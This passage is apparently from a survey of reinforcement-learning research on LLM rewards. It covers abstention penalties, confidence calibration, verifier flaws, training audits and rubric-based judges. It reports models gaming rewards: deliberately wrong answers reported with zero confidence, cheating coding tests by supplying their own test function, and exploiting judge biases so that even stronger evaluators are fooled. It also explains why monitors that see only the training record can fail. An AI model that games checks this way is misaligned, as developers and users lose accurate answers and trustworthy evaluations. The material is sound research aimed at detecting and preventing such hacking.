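Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if the guess has any chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. A developer who wants a threshold of t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). Developers can also set the threshold by rewarding abstention. If right answers, wrong answers and abstentions earn r, w and a, the threshold is (a − w)/(r − w), so scores of 1, 0 and 0.75 also give 75%.

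GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so this scoring can train the policy to guess. Suppose eight of 16 responses abstain, eight guess, and one guess is right. The average reward is 1/16, so abstaining has an advantage of −0.06, while the eight guesses average +0.06. Training makes guessing more common, although seven of the eight guesses were wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong guess, abstaining would have an advantage of +1.25 and guessing an average of −1.25.

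### The argument that scoring keeps hallucinations alive

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact, persist because answers are scored right or wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

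According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining produces factual errors even if the training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 others, but it has learned that sentences about birthdays end in a date. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once in the text, the base model should get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

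Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tried a cautious method, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so it would score worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When each question stated how much credit abstaining would earn, the cautious method scored higher than the plain one for every model and every penalty. With no penalty, the cautious method chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero with the plain method and would have done better by never answering.

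The argument is about which response scores best, and training does not always produce that response. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, so only about 4% of groups of 16 guesses would contain a right one. In the other groups, guessing and abstaining get the same score, so the model does not learn to prefer either. Most of the pressure to guess must therefore come from questions where guesses succeed more often, and it probably spreads through shared weights to questions where they almost never do. The SimpleQA experiment also does not settle whether developers would build more cautious models if benchmarks changed.

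Users sometimes want a model to guess. A mathematician who will check every proof in Lean loses little when the model's attempt fails. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the same model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. They concede that sorting answers into "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out answers that hedge or omit a doubtful detail.

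### Three-way rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of scoring by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The other earned +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. In GRPO, the second reward gives abstaining a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

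| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| From memory, two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| From memory, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With retrieved documents, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With retrieved documents, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

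The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. When the model had to rely on memory, it gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions it stopped abstaining on. When it could read retrieved documents, training also taught it to find more answers in them, so errors fell slightly.

The three-way reward lowered accuracy by about four points compared with the two-way reward and cut errors by half or more. The model trained with it also seems to have learned which questions to abstain on. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time. The language models that graded the answers made some mistakes, but three different graders gave similar results.

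Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. They conclude that 0 is best, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a score with the same 50% threshold. The best reward depends on how much worse an error is than no answer. If abstaining also earned half a point in the test, the model trained with +0.5 would come out ahead, by 51.6 to 49.2.

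### Confidence before and after RLVR

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Its stated confidence doesn't affect a right-or-wrong score, so one might expect training to leave that confidence unchanged.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then asked the model for its confidence in each answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last row shows results from training with a reward that also scores confidence.

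| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence also scored | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, but mainly because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. After training, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its confidence in a randomly chosen right answer was higher than in a randomly chosen wrong one only half the time, which is no better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, the model looked well calibrated because it was right about 90% of the time, close to the confidence it gave nearly every answer.

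On the other datasets RLVR made calibration worse, but this may not hold for every model. In the same team's tests outside HotpotQA, calibration error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2 and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Both models were overconfident before RLVR, and RLVR did not correct this.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence on the 2024 AIME from 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that right-or-wrong rewards force a policy to put all its probability on a single response. That claim is too strong, because any mixture of right responses earns the same reward. Plain gradient steps can still narrow the policy, however.

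### Scoring the stated confidence

The reward in the table's last row is called RLCR. If the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, it earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and
- −q² for a wrong one.

The squared terms are the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

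The last form shows that the model loses (q − p)² on average when its stated confidence q differs from p, its true chance of being right, so it scores best by stating p. An answer that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 60%, 0.20 with 100%, and 0 with 0%. An honest model scores p² on average, which rises with p, so it scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

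This reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a family of confidence rewards amounts to adding up scores from the abstention test at different thresholds. The RLCR reward equals the average score a model would get on that test if the threshold t were random, with density 2(1 − t), and the model answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded t.

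#### Wrong answers on purpose

The reward needs both parts, because the Brier score alone favors deliberately wrong answers. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, it earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

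Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this, unless the confidence score has too much weight. If the confidence score counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the same happens below about 65%, even without doubling. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on a version of HotpotQA that lacks some of the paragraphs.

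| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier part counts double | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the models were most likely to give up on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The outcome also depends on the data and the model. The last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, while the double Brier part did little harm on another. The larger model that Damani and colleagues trained with a logarithmic score on HotpotQA kept an accuracy of 59.5%.

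#### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR on HotpotQA or in mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%). Ma and colleagues found a larger loss on five mathematics benchmarks, where Qwen3-8B scored 4.3 points lower with RLCR than with their own method, which matched ordinary GRPO.

The theories behind these results are compatible. Damani and colleagues proved that the best policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, and Ma and colleagues analysed the training steps toward it. When a model is overconfident but more confident on right answers than on wrong ones, a step that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Ma and colleagues' method therefore rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It compares the confidence partly with the success rate of the whole group of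 responses, which is less noisy than the result of a single response. The method cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further by reading the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, rather than from a number the model writes, and training it directly. It reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared, in both mathematics and code. The conflict between accuracy and calibration seems to come more from how developers have trained the two together than from the goals themselves.

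### Whether the gains carry over

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but their models also learned to abstain on other factual questions. With retrieved documents, Llama's error rate fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, and accuracy rose on both. Without documents, the models were sometimes too cautious, and the accuracy of a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 7.9% to 3.6% on MuSiQue.

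On GSM8K math problems, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. A rival method, which trains the model to say "I don't know" on questions it had failed, transferred much worse. That model hadn't learned when to say "I don't know", and it declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, most of which it could have solved.

Improvements in the calibration of stated confidence carry over only partly to new datasets. RLCR roughly halved calibration error on datasets outside the training set, but the remaining 0.21 is seven times the error on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics, the error on other datasets was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RLVR. Models may also state high confidence in several answers that contradict each other. Users can't assume that when a model trained on mathematics states 80% confidence, it will be right as often in law as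 in mathematics.

### Whether guessing is reward hacking

When a model guesses because guesses sometimes earn reward, the verifier makes no mistake. It accepts no wrong answers, so the hacked share is zero, and reward rises only if the model gives more right answers. If the goal is right answers, this guessing is not reward hacking in either the loose or the strict sense.

For most users, however, a wrong answer is worse than none. By that standard, the Llama model in Wei's experiment hacked its reward in the strict sense. With the two-way reward and no documents, right answers rose by 2.7 points, but right answers minus wrong ones fell by about 10. A more accurate verifier would not fix this, because the fault is in what the developer chose to score. The deliberately wrong answers in Tan's experiments are reward hacking even if the only goal is more right answers, and they too occur when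 every verdict is correct.

Scoring confidence does not make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. The model learns to state the probability that its answer will be accepted, which equals the probability that the answer is right only if the verifier is accurate. The function that returns a middle entry always passes its four tests, so RLCR would teach the model to submit it with 100% confidence.

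## What correctness information beyond the verifier can do

In training, the function that returns a middle entry gets the same verdicts from the verifier as a correct median function. Moya and colleagues prove that no other sign, such as how fast the faulty function spreads or how it changes the weights, is reliable in general for catching it. To reduce accepted errors without losing correct responses, a developer needs information about correctness that the verifier does not supply.

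### Three limits of the training record

Moya and colleagues define the training record to include every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. It leaves out only independent evidence about which accepted responses are correct. Their proofs compare different labellings of the accepted responses as correct or wrong.

The training record cannot show whether the verifier has accepted wrong responses. Suppose a model is trained twice from the same weights with the same random choices, once under a labelling where every accepted response is correct and once under a labelling where some are wrong. The verifier's verdicts do not depend on the labelling, so both runs have the same responses, rewards and updates at every step, and their records are identical. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong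 in one of them. A randomized alarm goes off with the same probability in both runs, so it catches errors only as often as it raises false alarms.

Even if a developer knows that accepted errors exist, the record is not enough to identify them. If some responses are labelled correct and others are labelled accepted errors, swapping the labels leaves the record unchanged. A monitor therefore judges each response the same way under both labellings and is wrong under one of them. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or higher.

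The same swap shows that control can't be guaranteed. Suppose a controller uses the record to adjust each update and is designed to make accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer. With the labels swapped, it makes the same adjustments but suppresses the correct responses instead.

This limit also applies to penalties for diverging from the base model. If the policy's KL divergence from the base model is K, its probability of accepted errors can differ from the base model's by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.02 that is 10 percentage points, but the probability can rise or fall.

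Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty on steep reward gradients, a method others have proposed to counter reward hacking. In a small simulation, training without the penalty always met the controller's goal under one labelling and never met it under the swapped one. With the strongest penalty, training never met the goal under the first labelling and met it less than a quarter of the time under the swapped one.

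### What a monitor can know

The proofs allow every labelling, including one that marks the function returning a middle entry as correct and the functions computing medians as wrong. Anyone who knows what a median is can reject that labelling. The function's code is in the record, so a monitor that reads it and understands the task can find the mistake. Moya and colleagues accept this. Their results rule out a guarantee that holds for every labelling, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task.

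Such a monitor needs outside knowledge, but not necessarily an answer key. For example, the renaming test for the train problems relies only on knowing that a rule should not depend on the trains' names. The policy may also have learned what a median is during pretraining, so its judgement of its own code could be useful, but the record cannot confirm that this judgement is right.

Allowing for a verifier that sometimes rejects correct responses does not help, because it only adds more possible labellings.

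### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose using audits to change the update itself:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the verifier accepts some of them.
2. An auditor checks each accepted response with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
3. From the errors found, the training code estimates h, the direction in weight space that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. If the auditor checks one response in four, each error found counts four times, to stand in for those that nobody checked.
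4. From the verifier's rewards, the code estimates g, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest.
5. The code removes the part of h that lies along g, leaving v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g.
6. The code makes the ordinary update and then also moves the weights in the direction −v.

Step 5 protects correct responses because a small move along −v leaves the pass rate unchanged, so any probability the accepted errors lose goes to correct responses. For example, if the policy has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3), then the direction that favours correct responses is g − h = (0.5, −0.3), and v = (0, 0.3).

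| Direction of the correction | Accepted errors | Correct responses | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −h (without step 5) | −0.34 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| −v (with step 5) | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |

Ordinary training raises accepted errors at a rate of g·h = 0.5, so they become rarer only if the correction along −v is more than 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6, times as large as in the table. If h pointed exactly along g, no correction of this kind would work.

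The team first tested the method on contextual bandits, simple tasks in which the policy makes one choice and immediately gets a reward. When the policy was a small neural network and the auditor audited every error, the correction made errors rarer and correct responses more common throughout. Without step 5, errors and correct responses both became rarer at first. When the auditor could check only a fixed subset of the responses, many errors remained if the subset was small, but larger subsets reduced errors to almost zero, even outside the subset.

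The second test used the digit-replacement task on which GRPO had nearly eliminated correct answers. Each run generated 320 responses. Auditing every accepted response took 293 audits on average, and auditing a quarter of them took 72.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
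| With the correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With the correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without step 5 | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without step 5 | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Step 5 sped up learning but did not improve the final result, so most of the benefit came from the audits. With full audits, 85% of answers to a set of monitoring prompts were correct after five rounds with step 5, compared with 66% without it. Auditing every accepted response amounts to having a perfect verifier, so the result from auditing a quarter of them is more useful. But the task was easy to audit because a program could compute the right answer, and real audits may be slow or mistaken.

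#### Which responses to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of audits when training models to write code. One question is what reward to give an error that an audit catches. Suppose four of 16 responses pass, all by cheating. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, each cheat has an advantage of +0.75. If audits catch all four, lowering their rewards to 0 gives every response the same reward, so the group has no effect on the weights. Lowering them to −1 instead reverses the advantages, to −0.75 for the cheats and +0.25 for the rest.

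A cheating response also gains most when few other responses in its group pass, so the team audited the groups with the fewest passes first. They tested this on LeetCode programming problems, where the model could pass by supplying its own test function. About 24% of responses cheated at the start. When the team audited a third of the accepted responses, starting with the groups with the fewest passes, cheating fell almost to zero in all three runs. When they applied the same penalty but audited groups in random order, cheating rose to between 36% and 52%, compared with 53% without audits, and they used about twice as many audits. Auditing a fifth of accepted responses was enough when the groups with the fewest passes came first, but auditing a tenth was enough only if the team also scaled up the corrections.

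Random audits were enough for Moya's team, whose code made each correction at least as large as the ordinary update. Li and colleagues also suppressed cheating with random audits on the Countdown puzzles, by weighting each error they found to account for the ones they missed. But accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with their own method. They attribute the loss to noisier updates, at least for one of the two versions they tested.

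Less cheating does not always mean more correct answers. On LeetCode, the models trained with random-order audits cheated on about half of new problems, yet their accuracy was not detectably lower. The experiments also ran for only 40 training steps each and assumed a reliable auditor. If the auditor has a blind spot, training can push the policy towards it.

The number of audits needed also depends on the trick. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira's team replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some steps. Doing so every tenth step was enough to make training slower where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required doing so every second step.

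### Adding information before training

Audits are only one way to add information about correctness.

| Source | What it adds | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing the verifier | Wrong answers that someone thought to try | Writing the cases and a stricter checker | Tricks nobody thought of |
| Extra tests | More inputs with known results | Checking that the tests accept other valid solutions | Requirements no test covers |
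| Audits in training | Labels for what the policy writes now | A stronger check throughout the run | The auditor's blind spots |
| A rubric | A list of what a good answer needs | Writing the list and running a judge | Faults the list leaves out |
| A stronger judge | Fewer wrong verdicts on the same list | More computing per verdict | Faults in the list and errors that judges share |

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, which means giving a program many unusual inputs to find its faults. A script generates answers whose correctness is known in advance, runs them through a verifier and a stricter version of it, and records where the two disagree. The deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of the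 same cases.

The faulty mathematics verifier took the first number anywhere in a response and accepted about 100 of 120 wrong answers. When the stricter checks were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer made the most difference, reducing the number accepted to 28. Comparing numbers more exactly then reduced it to zero.

Ray also tested existing software and found that the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the developer requires that format. A checker built on the algebra program SymPy accepted none of the ten and all 40 correct answers, though it could parse fewer responses overall. A validator for tool calls rejected all 80 faulty calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A low rate of accepting wrong answers is therefore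 meaningful only if the verifier can also parse and accept good ones.

This kind of test costs little and needs no GPUs. It shows which wrong answers pass, which complements the audit by Arunkumar and colleagues of how often the verifier misranks answers. *Wrong the Same Way* gives a reason to start by fixing the bugs that let wrong answers pass on many prompts. But Ray planted the main bugs and did not train a language model, so the results do not show how much fuzzing would improve a real training run.

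Hardening tests can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi describe one project that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Another project they describe reduced the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks. Developers can also keep some tests out of the reward and use them to check whether reward and correctness have diverged. If developers later add those tests to the reward, the tests become part of the verifier, and the limits that Moya's team proved apply to the new verifier too.

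### Rubrics and the models that apply them

For tasks such as medical advice, no program can check the whole answer, so developers may have a language model judge it against a rubric of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, which they call verifier failure, or the response may meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric is badly designed.

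They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the judge's verdicts without affecting training. At regular intervals, they looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected. The panel also compared answers from before and after training on a seven-point scale, without using the rubric.

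| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

#### Verifier failure

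The strong judge greatly reduced verifier failure, and the share of its credits that were rejected did not grow during training. With the weak judge, that share grew by about 25 percentage points in medicine at each policy size (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met a criterion only in part, only implied a claim, or had content on roughly the right topic.

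The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared these models with human experts, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been right. The weak judge agreed with the experts less, and other evidence supports the finding that it misdirected training. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

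The team also found a warning sign that does not require the panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising to the end or close to it. This is consistent with the limits on the training record, because the measure relies on the policy's understanding of the rubric. It would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

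#### Faults in the rubric

Better verdicts did not correct the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07 points) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

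About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding claims, including false ones. This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights, and they ran each set-up only once. For the comparison without a rubric, they also told the judges to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, so the size of the reversal depends partly on that standard.

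#### Whether a stronger judge closes the gap

In these experiments, a stronger judge narrowed both gaps but did not close them. A better judge can also make the problem harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies learned to exploit every judge that did not write out its reasoning. Policies trained with judges that did write out their reasoning scored better with the stronger model used for evaluation, but they had learned to write answers that fooled that model too.

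*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, and warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If both judges wrongly give an answer a high score, the gap disappears even though the answer is no better.

Inspecting the training run may help detect reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi gave judges known biases, so the right diagnosis was clear. They report that policies learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and that an auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs. However, those biases were planted, and an auditing agent that shares a judge's mistaken view of a good answer could miss the same errors.
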